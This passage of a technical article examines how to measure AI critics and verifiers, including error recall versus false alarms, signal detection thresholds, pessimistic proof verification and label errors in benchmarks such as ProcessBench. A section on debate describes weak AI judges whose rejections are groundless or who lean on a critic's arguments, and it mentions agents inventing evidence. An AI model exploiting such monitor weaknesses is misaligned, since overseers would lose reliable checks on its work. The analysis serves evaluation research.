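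The arithmetic mean of the two rates rose in all 15 combinations, significantly in six. It probably rose because all three models flagged too readily at first, so a more lenient threshold was closer to the midpoint. Someone who looked only at the mean might instead conclude that the earlier exchange had made the models better critics. With reasoning switched on, the models' initial false alarm rate was much lower, about 6%, and the mean no longer rose.

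The result may not hold for every model. The researchers selected models whose false alarm rate responded to explicit instructions about strictness, and two Gemma models failed that test. In one of them, Gemma-4-31B, the earlier audit and repair raised false alarms by 1.6 points. Instructions also don't set the threshold reliably. A prompt that strongly urged leniency lowered Ministral's false alarm rate by 14 points, but lowered Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's by less than 2, which could be chance.

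Context can also make a critic reject more. In *Beyond Accuracy*, AI overseers rejected more work when they saw more detailed records of how it was done. In the arm where rejections rose more, accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, while the criterion went from −0.94 to −1.58 and d′ from 2.42 to 2.68. The researchers attribute the whole fall in accuracy to the criterion. That seems right, but d′ is a poor guide to ability here, because the overseers with the most detailed records caught every one of about 285 planted errors. An error recall of 100% makes d′ infinite, so the researchers applied a standard correction that treats the rate as slightly below 100%. The corrected d′ depends on the number of planted errors, and would have been about 3.3 if there had been ten times as many and the overseers had caught them all.

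### Putting error recall first

Some researchers would report both rates but work mainly on error recall. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (ICML 2026) argues for this approach when checking mathematical proofs. In its tests, strong and weak critics accepted correct proofs at similar rates and differed mainly in how many errors they found. Finding an error is also more informative than finding none, because the critic may have overlooked a flaw. *Proof Verification Is Obligation Coverage*, a later paper, gives a logical reason for the asymmetry. One fatal flaw is enough to reject a proof, but accepting it requires every condition, case and dependency to hold.

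Pessimistic verification checks a proof several times and rejects it if any check finds a flaw. The simplest version reviews the whole proof each time. Another splits the proof into short passages and examines each one closely, with the full proof available as context. The progressive version combines the two by reviewing the whole proof first, then its halves, then smaller parts. It stops as soon as it finds an error, which saves work when many proofs are wrong.

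These results are for GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model, on 300 olympiad-level proofs graded by people. The error recall for a single check follows from its correct recall and balanced F1, and d′ and c follow from the two rates.

| GPT-5-mini | Single check | Progressive verification |
|---|---|---|
| Error recall | about 68% | 84.2% |
| Correct recall | 92.3% | 85.7% |
| Balanced F1 | 78 | 85 |
| d′ | 1.9 | 2.1 |
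| c | +0.5 | 0.0 |

The changes were similar on a set of 1,000 proofs, where error recall rose from about 66% to 81.6% and correct recall fell from 91.7% to 85.0%. In signal detection terms, most of the improvement came from a stricter threshold, with perhaps a small gain in the ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The stricter threshold helped because GPT-5-mini had flagged too little, but it would have hurt a critic that already flagged too much, such as Ministral-3-14B in the audit-and-repair study.

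Majority voting also uses several checks, but in these experiments it had almost no effect, as Pandit and colleagues had found earlier. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each of 11 independent checks has a 30% chance of detecting a subtle flaw. The chance that at least one detects it is 98%, but the chance that a majority do is only 8%, so voting usually overrules the few checks that found the flaw. Voting does protect correct proofs, however. If each check has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a correct proof, a majority vote would almost never reject the proof, while the pessimistic rule would reject it 43% of the time.

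Real checks by the same model are far from independent, so the pessimistic rule rejects fewer correct proofs than this suggests. If the 12 reviews had been independent, GPT-5-mini's correct recall would have fallen from 92% to about 38%. But the published balanced F1 for 12 reviews is 87, which is possible only if both rates are at least 77%, so the reviews must have objected mostly to the same correct proofs. Running 12 reviews cost 12 times as much as a single check, while the progressive version cost about 2.4 times as much as a single check and scored nearly as well as the 12 reviews.

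Weaker models gained more error recall from the pessimistic rule but also lost more correct recall. The researchers think the loss is overstated for stronger models, because a hand audit suggested that many of the rejected "correct" proofs contained errors. *Proof Verification Is Obligation Coverage* addresses the loss by adding a check that each flaw reported in a rejection is really in the proof.

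Prioritizing error recall makes sense when proofs are often wrong and any error is unacceptable. For other uses, catching more errors may not justify rejecting more correct proofs. If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the figures for GPT-5-mini imply that progressive verification gives fewer wrong verdicts only when more than about 30% of proofs are wrong.

*Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* also tested the method in a system where Gemini 3 Pro revised its proofs until the checker accepted them. On the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the model scored 13 of 42 points without checking, 17 with 12 whole-proof reviews and 22 with progressive verification. Six problems allow only a tentative conclusion, and the score on one of them fell from 6 to 4 after checking.

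### False alarms from the critic's own miscalculations

In signal detection theory, a false alarm is an item whose level of suspicion happened to pass the threshold. A critic that recomputes an answer can also raise a false alarm simply because it miscalculated. In *MedPhysBench*, Nusrat (2026) tested 12 models as critics and examined how far such mistakes explain the false alarms of the seven less reliable ones.

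The benchmark covers calculations that medical physicists make, for example to set the dose of a radiotherapy machine. In the relevant part, each set of inputs produces three separate tasks: doing the calculation, checking a colleague's full worksheet, and checking only the colleague's final result. Half of the worksheets and results contain one planted error, usually a large one. Computer code supplies the reference answers, so no human or AI judge has to decide who is right.

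In both checking tasks, five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, caught at least 96.7% of the errors and raised false alarms on at most 4% of correct items. The other seven were less reliable, and six of them raised more false alarms when they saw only the result. For gpt-oss-120b, hiding the working raised error recall from 83% to 97% and false alarms from 5% to 25%. d′ barely changed, from 2.6 to 2.5, but c fell from +0.35 to −0.58, so this is apparently another threshold shift.

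Nusrat then simulated a critic that flags a result if the model's own answer to the same calculation differs from it by more than the allowed tolerance, or if the model gave no answer.

| Model | False alarms, result only | False alarms of the simulated critic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.0% | 12.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24.7% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0% | 20.7% |
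| Mistral Large 3 | 84.7% | 19.3% |

For five of the seven models, including the first three in the table, the simulated rate was within three points of the real one. So gpt-oss-120b may be recomputing the answer and often getting it wrong, which would look like a lower threshold. Miscalculation can't explain most of Mistral Large 3's false alarms, or many of DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

Similar rates don't show that the same mistakes were responsible for both. Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 60% of correct results when it had failed the matching calculation and 3% when it had solved it, but this gap could arise because some types of calculation are harder, and a model might both miscalculate and object more often on those. Nusrat found no link between failing a calculation and raising a false alarm on it within a single type and level of difficulty, although few groups contained enough variation to test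 this. The values that models proposed as corrections are also mixed evidence. They matched the model's own earlier answer in 11 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 16 false alarms, but in only 4 of gpt-oss-120b's 37.

The link is clearest in a follow-up test of one error, which used 20 calculations that need a correction for the distance between the radiation source and the patient. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left the correction out every time it did the calculation itself. When it checked results, it accepted all 20 that lacked the correction and flagged 19 of the 20 correct ones, each time proposing the uncorrected figure. Its error recall was 0% and its correct recall 5%, so reversing its verdicts would have raised them to 100% and 95%. Changing its threshold for flagging errors would not have helped much, because its misconception led it to confuse correct results with incorrect ones.

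However, models that could do a calculation correctly didn't always check it well. GPT-6 Luna applied the correction in 17 of its own 20 calculations but accepted 16 of 20 worksheets that left it out. Claude Opus 5.5 applied it in all 20 of its own but accepted 6 of the 20 wrong results and flagged 6 of the 20 correct ones. Nusrat chose this error after seeing the main results, so the test shows that such failures happen but not how common they are.

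### When neither critic is better on both rates

One argument for a single score is that two rates alone often don't determine which critic to choose. When GPT-6 Luna and gpt-oss-120b checked results without the working, gpt-oss-120b caught 145 of the 150 errors and GPT-6 Luna caught 142. But gpt-oss-120b also raised 37 false alarms on 150 correct results, compared with 18 for GPT-6 Luna.

How often this happens depends on the critics being compared. Ten models took the full test in *MedPhysBench*, which makes 45 pairs. In 37 of them, one model was at least as good on both rates in the result checks and better on one, so the two could be ranked without averaging the rates. The same becomes true of six of the other eight pairs if one leaves out seven items that Nusrat later found to be flawed. Some of the differences are small enough to be chance, but most pairs have a clear winner because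 the models differ so widely in ability.

When two settings of the same critic are compared, one is much less likely to be better on both rates. Progressive verification raised GPT-5-mini's error recall and lowered its correct recall. The earlier audit and repair did the opposite to all three models in the table above, and hiding the working from gpt-oss-120b improved one rate and worsened the other. A developer adjusting a critic will face this trade-off most of the time, and an average of the two rates is most likely to mislead in these cases.

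If the threshold is adjustable, d′ can sometimes show which critic is better. It is 2.8 for GPT-6 Luna and 2.5 for gpt-oss-120b, which suggests that GPT-6 Luna would catch more errors at the same false alarm rate, if the equal-spread assumption holds. If the threshold is fixed, the user needs a further criterion. One option is to limit false alarms, as Nie and colleagues do, and a limit of 15% would rule out gpt-oss-120b. The other is to weigh misses and false alarms by how bad each one is. On this evenly mixed set, gpt-oss-120b is the better choice only if a miss is more than about six times as bad as a false alarm. Where 1% of results are wrong, a miss would have to be more than 600 times as bad.

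## What counts as catching an error

A critic can notice that a solution is wrong without knowing where, and it can reject a wrong solution for a mistaken reason. An evaluator has to decide whether such cases count as catches, and the decision can change error recall a great deal. Pandit and colleagues scored the same critics on three tasks in Hard2Verify, with these error recalls:

| Critic | Rejecting a wrong solution | Flagging each wrong step | Naming the first wrong step |
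|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 79% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59% | 44% | 26% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16% | 10% | 1% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 96% | 26% | 5% |

In the first column, a critic gets credit for catching a wrong solution if it flags any step, even a correct one. Skywork-PRM-7B scores highest in that column because it flags about half of all correct steps, so almost every solution gets at least one flag.

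### The location rule

ProcessBench uses the strictest of these tasks, in which the critic must name the first wrong step. For a correct solution, the critic only has to say there is no error, so the standard for catching errors is stricter than the standard for accepting correct solutions. A miss can mean that the critic accepted the solution, objected to an earlier step, or noticed only a later consequence of the mistake.

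Llama-3.1-8B rejected nearly every correct OlympiadBench solution and probably rejected nearly every wrong one too. Yet its published error recall is only 32.4%, because it usually named the wrong step. If Zheng and colleagues had asked only whether each solution was correct, its error recall would probably have been close to 100%, and only its low correct recall would have revealed a problem.

Locating errors is hard for people too. Among the Omni-MATH solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept, the first three experts agreed on 80% of the correct solutions but only 48% of the wrong ones.

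### What a guess would score

Suppose a solution has eight steps, and a critic picks at random among the eight steps and "no error". The critic has a one-in-nine chance of being right whether or not the solution contains an error, so both rates are about 11%.

More generally, suppose a critic flags a fraction $q$ of solutions at random and then names one of $n$ steps at random. Its error recall is $q/n$ and its correct recall is $1-q$. The best balanced F1 it can get, by choosing $q$ well, is

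$$\frac{2}{(1+\sqrt{n})^2}.$$

With a single step this is 50%, the usual score for a coin flip. With eight steps it is under 14%.

| Blind guesser, eight-step solutions | Error recall | Correct recall | Arithmetic mean | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 100% | 50 | 0 |
| Flags half, names a random step | 6% | 50% | 28 | 11 |
| Picks evenly among the nine answers | 11% | 11% | 11 | 11 |
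| Flags 74%, names a random step | 9% | 26% | 18 | 14 |

Hard2Verify solutions have 9.3 steps on average, so a critic that guessed without reading them would score about 12 at best. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 37.3, about three times that, although Pandit and colleagues called its result worse than guessing. The published percentages are consistent with a test containing 82 wrong solutions, of which the model flagged 64 and correctly located the error in 23. Picking a step at random in each of the 64 flagged solutions would have located about seven errors.

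The remark does fit Skywork-PRM-7B, whose balanced F1 is 8.4. It flagged 70 of 73 wrong solutions but correctly identified the wrong step in only four, probably because it flags steps so often that its first flag usually comes before the real mistake.

A threshold of 50 makes more sense for the arithmetic mean, because a critic that accepts every solution scores 50. But Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores only 41.8, even though it finds errors and the critic that accepts everything finds none. So under the location rule, no fixed score on either mean separates skill from guessing.

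Even a uniform guess may be too weak a comparison. Zheng and colleagues found that many first errors come early, often in steps two to six of solutions in the two olympiad-level subsets. A guesser who knew this could do better than one who picked steps uniformly. Evaluators could publish the score of a critic that always names the most common position of the first error.

### Asking for the first error, or for every step

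An evaluator can ask a critic for the first wrong step, or have it label every step and take the first one it marks as wrong. Pandit and colleagues tried both with 23 prompted models. Labeling every step raised balanced F1 for 12 models and lowered it for 11. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 52.46 to 62.78, while Seed-OSS-36B's fell from 45.18 to 33.55.

They suggest that labeling makes a model inspect each step more closely, which helps only models that are good enough at checking steps. The two rates give a different picture for some models. The published means imply these counts, with the direct question before the arrow and step labels after it:

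| Critic | First errors named, of 158 | Correct solutions accepted, of 42 | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99 → 107 | 33 → 36 | 69.7 → 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83 → 81 | 22 → 34 | 52.5 → 62.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 → 38 | 34 → 41 | 39.3 → 38.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 48 → 32 | 37 → 41 | 45.2 → 33.6 |

Asking models to label every step, instead of finding the first incorrect one, raised correct recall for 19 of the 23 models and error recall for only ten. GPT-5 got better at finding errors, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's whole gain came from accepting 12 more correct solutions. Seed-OSS-36B also accepted more correct solutions, but it missed a third of the errors it had found before. The main effect seems to be that models reject fewer solutions, perhaps because a request to find the first incorrect step implies that there is one.

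The step labels also show how often a critic rejects a wrong solution but flags the wrong step. GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 wrong solutions, and its first flag was on the right step in 107 of those 148, or 72%. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected 93, and its first flag was on the right step in 38 of them, or 41%. Some of the misplaced flags may still be useful, since an objection one step late can help a reader find the mistake.

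### How step verdicts compound

If a critic passes a solution only when it accepts every step, even a small false alarm rate per step can make it reject many correct solutions. A critic that accepts each correct step 95% of the time, independently, passes a correct ten-step solution with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. To pass 95% of such solutions, it would have to accept 99.5% of correct steps. If it accepted 99% of correct steps, it would pass only 37% of correct hundred-step proofs.

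A critic's verdicts on the steps of a solution aren't independent. GPT-5 accepted 94% of the correct steps in Hard2Verify. If its verdicts were independent, it would pass about 59% of correct nine-step solutions, but it passed 86% of the fully correct solutions. Its false alarms may cluster in a few solutions, or they may fall mostly on the correct steps of flawed solutions, for example just before the step that the experts marked.

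Misses also tend to occur together in the same solution. A wrong solution in Hard2Verify has about five wrong steps on average, and Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 44% of wrong steps. If its verdicts on those steps were independent, it would flag at least one of five about 94% of the time, but it rejected only 59% of wrong solutions. A critic that misses a mistake is less likely to flag the steps that build on it. Results from a test on single steps, like the one Chen and colleagues used for their self-play critic, therefore can't be used to predict how many whole solutions a critic would judge correctly.

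### Errors that follow from earlier errors

Suppose a solution miscalculates $x$ as 2 instead of 3, and every later step uses the wrong value without making a new mistake. Zheng and colleagues consider it debatable whether those later steps are correct, so they ask critics to find only the first error. Pandit and colleagues count every step that depends on a mistake as wrong.

The choice of what counts as catching an error can reverse the ranking of two critics. Suppose step 4 of a ten-step solution contains a mistake, and all the later steps depend on it. One critic flags only step 4, while another misses step 4 but flags steps 5 to 10.

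| Scoring rule | Flags only step 4 | Flags steps 5 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the solution | caught | caught |
| Name the first error | caught | missed |
| Judge every step, later steps count as wrong | error recall 14% | error recall 86% |
| Judge every step on its own merits | error recall 100%, no false alarms | error recall 0%, six false alarms |

Someone repairing the solution would much prefer the critic that flags only step 4. Counting dependent steps as errors also raises the error share and gives more weight to solutions that go wrong early.

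The problem is more complicated for AI agents, which can recover from a mistake or try something that turns out to be useless. Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, collected 1,000 runs in which agents searched for information, called software tools or dealt with simulated customers. Human annotators gave each of the 8,509 steps one of three labels:

- **+1** for a step that is correct and advances the task.
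- **0** for a reasonable step that makes little difference, such as opening a valid web address that returns an error.
- **−1** for a step that is wrong or harmful, such as inventing evidence or repeating a failed action unchanged.

After a mistake, every step that depends on it is also labeled −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to an unrelated part of the task. An agent that gives up early therefore gets fewer −1 labels. Fan and colleagues noticed this with the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which completed the fewest tasks but had a fairly high share of correct steps.

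The neutral label avoids punishing an agent for exploring, but neither error recall nor correct recall has a place for it. If neutral steps count as correct, a critic that labels one harmful raises a false alarm, but if they count as errors, a critic that accepts one misses an error. Only about 5% of the steps are neutral, but they were the hardest for the critics to judge and were often labeled +1.

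Fan and colleagues report two kinds of accuracy instead of the two rates. The best of 20 critics, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched on, labeled 81.6% of steps correctly and was right about the first error in 65.8% of runs. The second figure includes runs without errors, which a critic gets right by labeling no step −1, so it doesn't show how many first errors the critic located. The published label shares imply that a critic labeling every step +1 would get a step accuracy of about 63%, and eight of the 20 critics scored 60% or less.

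To test the rule about dependent steps, Fan and colleagues had critics choose the best of eight runs on each task from GAIA, a set of research questions. When DeepSeek-V3.2 in reasoning mode followed the rule, 64.2% of the runs it chose succeeded, compared with 50.9% when it judged each step separately. Gemini 3 Flash without extended reasoning also did better with the rule, but DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning did slightly worse. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 53 tasks, in which case the largest difference is seven tasks.

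### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A critic can reject a wrong solution without finding its fault. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which examines critics of computer-chip designs written as code, points out that a critic that rejects most code will also "catch" most bugs. In the study, two AI judges compared the explanations for 1,309 correct detections with the actual bugs and found that 94% named the real defect. But Llama 3.3 70B correctly explained only 41% of the buggy designs.

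*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines how judges reach their verdicts. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In some formats, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution before the judge decided. Claude Opus reviewed a sample of the transcripts. For the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, Claude Opus labeled between 30% and 75% of the correct rejections "lucky", depending on the format, because the judge hadn't done the work that would justify them.

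These figures are rough because Claude Opus was the only reviewer, nobody checked its labels against human ones, and it read only about 20 transcripts for each type of outcome. With 20 transcripts, an observed share of 30% is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 54%.

"Lucky" may also be too strong. A judge that rejected solutions at random would also reject correct ones. In the full debate format, the published figures imply that the judge rejected about 57% of wrong solutions and 11% or 12% of correct ones. If groundless objections were equally common for correct and wrong solutions, only about one in five of its correct rejections would be due to luck. Wrong solutions might attract more groundless objections, which would raise that share. Some of the rejections that Claude Opus called lucky were probably informed by something the judge hadn't checked for itself, such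 as the critic's argument.

A judge that relies on others' arguments can have good rates until those arguments get worse, and the rates may not reveal this risk. When the judge gpt-oss-20B saw only the arguments of the model defending the solution, it did its own checking in 82% of the correct verdicts that were reviewed. When a critic was added, this fell to 31%. Yet wrongly accepted solutions made up 13.5% of all cases in both setups, and wrongly rejected ones fell only from 4.6% to 3.4%.

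An explanation can also be partly right. One program in the study printed 4 for the input 0 instead of the correct answer, 1. The critic named this input but predicted that the program would print 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, accepted the program with 99% confidence, based on a nonexistent line of code that handled the case. A test that checked only the verdict, or one that ran the program on the named input, would credit the critic with a catch, but a strict grader of explanations might not.

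### Scoring a critique by its correction

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) propose in *RealCritic* to judge a critique by whether it leads to a right answer. They first had graduate students read critiques that Qwen2.5-72B wrote of solutions to 100 mathematics problems. The model's verdict was right in 81.3% of cases, but about a third of those critiques were poor. In some of the poor ones, the model accepted a correct solution while claiming to find an error in one of its steps, so that third isn't the share of rejections made for the wrong reason. The study also classed critiques with a wrong verdict as high quality if they didn't contradict themselves, and these made up 14.6% of all cases.

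In the main test, a model criticizes a solution and then corrects it, scoring a point if the final answer is right. Half of the 2,093 solutions already have right answers, so a model that changed nothing would score about 50%. The best model, o1-mini, now long out of date, averaged 65.6%. GPT-4o averaged 55.1%, but it scored only 37.0% on multiple-choice science questions, where it changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Tang and colleagues report these two kinds of change separately, which shows much the same trade-off as error recall and correct recall.

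This test rewards useful criticism, but it also measures how well the critic can solve the problem. A model that finds the mistake but can't repair it gets no credit. Llama-3.1-70B repaired 85% of wrong solutions to grade-school problems and 19% of those to olympiad problems. The scores don't show whether it failed to notice the mistakes in the olympiad solutions or noticed them but couldn't fix them.

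A model can also ignore the solution and solve the problem itself. Four of the six models got a higher average from solving the problems directly than from correcting other models' solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-72B averaged 67.6% when solving directly and 58.7% when correcting. Tang and colleagues told the models to criticize first, and 98% complied in a manual check of 100 responses. But a model could follow that format and still base its criticism on an answer it had worked out itself.

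Scoring only the final answer can also miss false alarms. A model that objects to a correct solution and then reaches the same answer another way gets full credit, even though a user who read the objection would have wasted time on it. A solution that reaches the right answer through a faulty step is also treated as correct, although ProcessBench would count it as wrong.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) requires a critic to support its objection with evidence that someone can check within a fixed budget, such as a counterexample, a failing test or a contradiction. The critic doesn't have to supply a correction, so it can get credit for spotting a fault it can't repair, but it gets none for a lucky rejection. However, some faults have no short demonstration. A proof may reach a true conclusion through an unjustified step, so no counterexample exists. The protocol has a separate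 category for answers that can't be checked because a critical step is missing or unexplained, but deciding whether a step needed more explanation again takes judgment.

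## How wrong labels and the choice of solutions move the two rates

An evaluator needs an answer key to measure either rate, and the people or programs that produce the key make mistakes. Suppose annotators overlook a flaw and label a solution correct. A critic that finds the flaw is then scored as raising a false alarm, while a critic that misses it gets credit for accepting correct work. Errors missing from the key therefore lower the measured acceptance rate of strong critics more than that of weak ones.

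### The cost of a hidden error

Let $m$ be the share of solutions labeled correct that are really wrong. A critic accepts the truly correct ones at its true correct recall, and accepts the hidden errors whenever it misses them. If hidden errors are as easy to catch as other errors,

$$\text{measured correct recall} = (1-m) \times \text{correct recall} + m \times (1-\text{error recall}),$$

which simplifies to

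$$\text{measured correct recall} = \text{correct recall} - m \times J.$$

The loss is proportional to Youden's J, so it is zero for a critic that does no better than chance and rises to the full $m$ for a perfect critic.

| 1,000 solutions labeled correct, 100 of them really wrong | Strong critic | Weak critic |
|---|---|---|
| True error recall | 90% | 20% |
| True correct recall | 97% | 95% |
| Truly correct solutions accepted, of 900 | 873 | 855 |
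| Hidden errors accepted, of 100 | 10 | 80 |
| Measured correct recall | 88.3% | 93.5% |

The strong critic is better on both rates, but the weak one appears to accept more correct work. This apparent reversal in acceptance rates occurs once more than 2.8% of the solutions labeled correct are wrong. An evaluator who allowed at most 10% false alarms would reject the strong critic and keep the weak one.

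Keys also contain the opposite mistake. If a share $n$ of the solutions labeled wrong are really correct, measured error recall falls by $n \times J$ in the same way. Adding the two rates gives

$$\text{measured } J = (1-m-n) \times J.$$

Every critic's J shrinks by the same factor, so balanced accuracy still ranks critics correctly as long as $m+n$ is below 1. This assumes that hidden errors are no harder to find than the rest, but annotators have already missed them once. Suppose two critics both accept 98% of correct solutions. The first catches 95% of the known errors and 70% of the hidden ones, and the second catches 93% and 20%. If 10% of the solutions labeled correct are wrong, the critics' measured correct recalls are 91.2% and 96.2%. The second critic then has the higher balanced accuracy, 94.6% to 93.1%, even though it catches fewer errors of both kinds.

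### Two reviews of false alarms

Two research groups have read through critics' false alarms by hand to see how many were real, and their results look very different.

The first review, in *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions*, used IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 olympiad-level proofs graded by people. Only proofs with the full seven points counted as correct. The researchers took full-mark proofs that critics had rejected under progressive verification and sorted the objections into three kinds. Critical objections identified a serious error or gap that the graders had missed. Minor objections concerned a typo or an easily repaired slip, and nonsense objections were ones where the critic had misunderstood the proof.

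| Kind of objection | Gemini 3 Pro (10 cases) | GPT-5 (20 cases) | GPT-5-mini (20 cases) | Qwen3-30B-A3B (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Minor | 0 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Nonsense | 2 | 2 | 4 | 18 |

The researchers conclude that most of the disputed rejections by the three stronger models (27 of 50) were right, but for GPT-5 alone, fewer than half were. Rejections over minor objections shouldn't count in the critics' favor, because the prompt told them to accept proofs with only small, fixable problems. The reviewers had also developed the method they were testing, and that method looks better when disputed rejections are found to be justified.

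Even so, the effect on the rates is large. GPT-5-mini rejected about 15% of the "correct" proofs under this method. If half of those rejections were justified, at least 7% of the proofs labeled correct are wrong, and the model's true correct recall is about 92%, not 85%. Because only 20 cases were reviewed, the share of wrong labels implied by these rejections could be from about 4% to 11%.

In the second review, part of their audit-and-repair experiment, Mazaheri and Mazaheri examined 50 false alarms that Ministral-3-14B had raised on ProcessBench with no earlier exchange in its context. They judged 41 (82%) wrong and eight defensible under a stricter reading, while one exposed a suspected label error. In one of the 41, the model's output stated that a multiplication was correct and then that "the unit isolation is logically inconsistent". Seven of the 20 objections to logic were defensible,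 compared with none of the 21 objections to arithmetic or algebra. One author did the whole audit, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have agreed.

Most of the difference between the reviews probably comes from the critics. The share of a critic's measured false alarms that are really caught errors is

$$\frac{m \times \text{error recall}}{\text{measured false alarm rate}}.$$

With reasoning switched off and at most 40 words to justify each verdict, Ministral-3-14B flagged 69% of the correct solutions. If 5% of the labels were wrong and it caught 90% of those hidden errors, they would make up only 6.5% of its false alarms. For a critic that caught the same share of errors but had a measured false alarm rate of 6%, hidden errors would make up 75% of the false alarms. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the weakest critic in the first review, fits this explanation. It checked the same proofs as GPT-5,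 but 18 of its 20 objections were nonsense, a share similar to Ministral's.

The benchmarks may also differ, since nearly half of the ProcessBench solutions in the experiment answer problems from GSM8K and MATH, which are easier to label than olympiad proofs. One label error in 50 false alarms suggests that about 1.4% of ProcessBench's "correct" solutions are wrong, but with only one case, the share could be as high as about 7%. The two reviews therefore don't contradict each other about how common wrong labels are.

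The audit also provides little evidence about better critics on ProcessBench. With reasoning switched on, the two Qwen models in the experiment had false alarm rates of about 6%. If 1.4% of the labels are wrong and these models caught the error in every mislabeled solution, nearly a quarter of their false alarms would be justified.

### How ProcessBench got its labels

Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics, who had to pass an examination and complete a tutorial. The annotators still hesitated when unsure how to solve a problem, so they also received reference solutions.

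Three experts judged each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined. The solution stayed in the set only if three experts agreed that it had no error or agreed on the first wrong step. Zheng and colleagues discarded the rest, about 30%. They also dropped the few solutions, less than 1%, that the experts had judged correct despite a wrong final answer.

| Subset | First three experts agreed, correct solutions | First three experts agreed, wrong solutions | Solutions with a correct final answer that contain an error |
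|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.9% | 66.7% | 3.5% |
| MATH | 91.9% | 59.4% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 85.0% | 52.8% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 80.1% | 47.8% | 51.8% |

Agreement among the experts falls as the problems get harder. It is lower for wrong solutions partly because the experts also had to agree on where the error was.

Requiring three matching verdicts removes careless mistakes much better than it removes mistakes that experts tend to share. If each of five experts independently has a 20% chance of overlooking an error, the chance that at least three overlook it is about 6%. If the error is subtle enough that each has a 60% chance of overlooking it, that chance rises to 68%. Zheng and colleagues warn that some labels may be wrong, especially for the olympiad-level problems.

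They also note that discarding solutions may have removed particularly hard problems. This probably made the remaining labels more reliable, but it may also have made the benchmark easier than the work a critic would meet in practice.

The solutions in Hard2Verify went through one round of annotation and three of review. Pandit and colleagues report that grading a solution took 90 minutes on average and reviewing it took 63. But only 42 of the 200 solutions are entirely correct, so each wrong label among them can change correct recall by more than two percentage points. GPT-5 rejected six of the 42, which gives it a correct recall of 86% on whole solutions. If two of those six contained real errors, its correct recall would be 90%.

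### Labels based on final answers

Checking only the final answer takes much less work than having experts read every step. The last column of the table above shows how this affects a critic that judges reasoning. Each percentage is the subset's value of $m$ if every solution with a correct final answer counted as correct. A perfect critic's measured correct recall would then be 96.5% on GSM8K, 81.2% on MATH, 67.8% on OlympiadBench and 48.2% on Omni-MATH. It would seem to get worse as problems got harder, even though it never made a mistake. A critic that accepted every solution would score 100% on all four subsets.

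These percentages come from open models from 2024 and may be lower for current ones. The problem also disappears if the critic only judges whether the final answer is right, because a flawed step that doesn't affect the answer then doesn't count as an error. Evaluators who use final-answer labels should therefore ask the critic about the answer, not the reasoning.

The reference answer, or the program that compares answers with it, may be wrong. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists re-grade answers that six benchmarks had marked as incorrect. On the three benchmarks drawn from public exercises and examinations, the physicists attributed only four of 152 apparent errors to the model, GPT-5.6-Sol, and the other 148 to faulty grading or faulty questions. One grading program gave no credit for $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the answer key had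 the same quantity written as $\sqrt{6}P/18$. The physicists looked only at questions where every attempt by the model had been marked wrong, so 148 of 152 is not the benchmarks' overall error rate. But someone who built a critic test from these "wrong" answers would record a missed error every time a critic accepted one that was right.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that label errors in older benchmarks, including GSM8K, reappear in newer benchmarks built from them, sometimes in many generated variants. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that wrong references affect about 20% of the labels in PRM800K. If 20% of the labels in each class were wrong, and hidden errors were no harder to catch than others, a critic's measured J would be only 60% of its true value. Chen and colleagues' self-play critic reached a measured balanced accuracy of 75.8 on PRM800K steps,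 which would then correspond to a true value of 93.

### The same critic on different solutions

Correct labels would not make the two rates fixed properties of a critic. The rates don't change when only the error share changes, but in practice other things usually change with it. ProcessBench shows how much this can matter. Each cell gives error recall followed by correct recall, for models that are now old:

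| Critic | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 88.9% / 97.9% | 83.5% / 95.1% | 80.2% / 95.6% | 74.8% / 91.7% |
| GPT-4o | 70.0% / 91.2% | 54.4% / 76.6% | 45.8% / 58.4% | 45.2% / 65.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72.5% / 96.9% | 43.3% / 94.6% | 31.0% / 94.1% | 28.2% / 90.5% |

GPT-4o gave the right answer on 80% of the GSM8K solutions and 50% of the Omni-MATH ones. If its two rates had stayed the same as on GSM8K, Omni-MATH's larger share of solutions with errors would have lowered this figure only to 75%. The other 25 points of the 30-point drop come from changes in the rates.

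Harder problems are only one possible reason. The olympiad solutions also have more steps, which makes the first error harder to locate, and Zheng and colleagues left out the weakest models when collecting these solutions. The table can't separate the difficulty of a problem from the skill of the model that wrote the solution.

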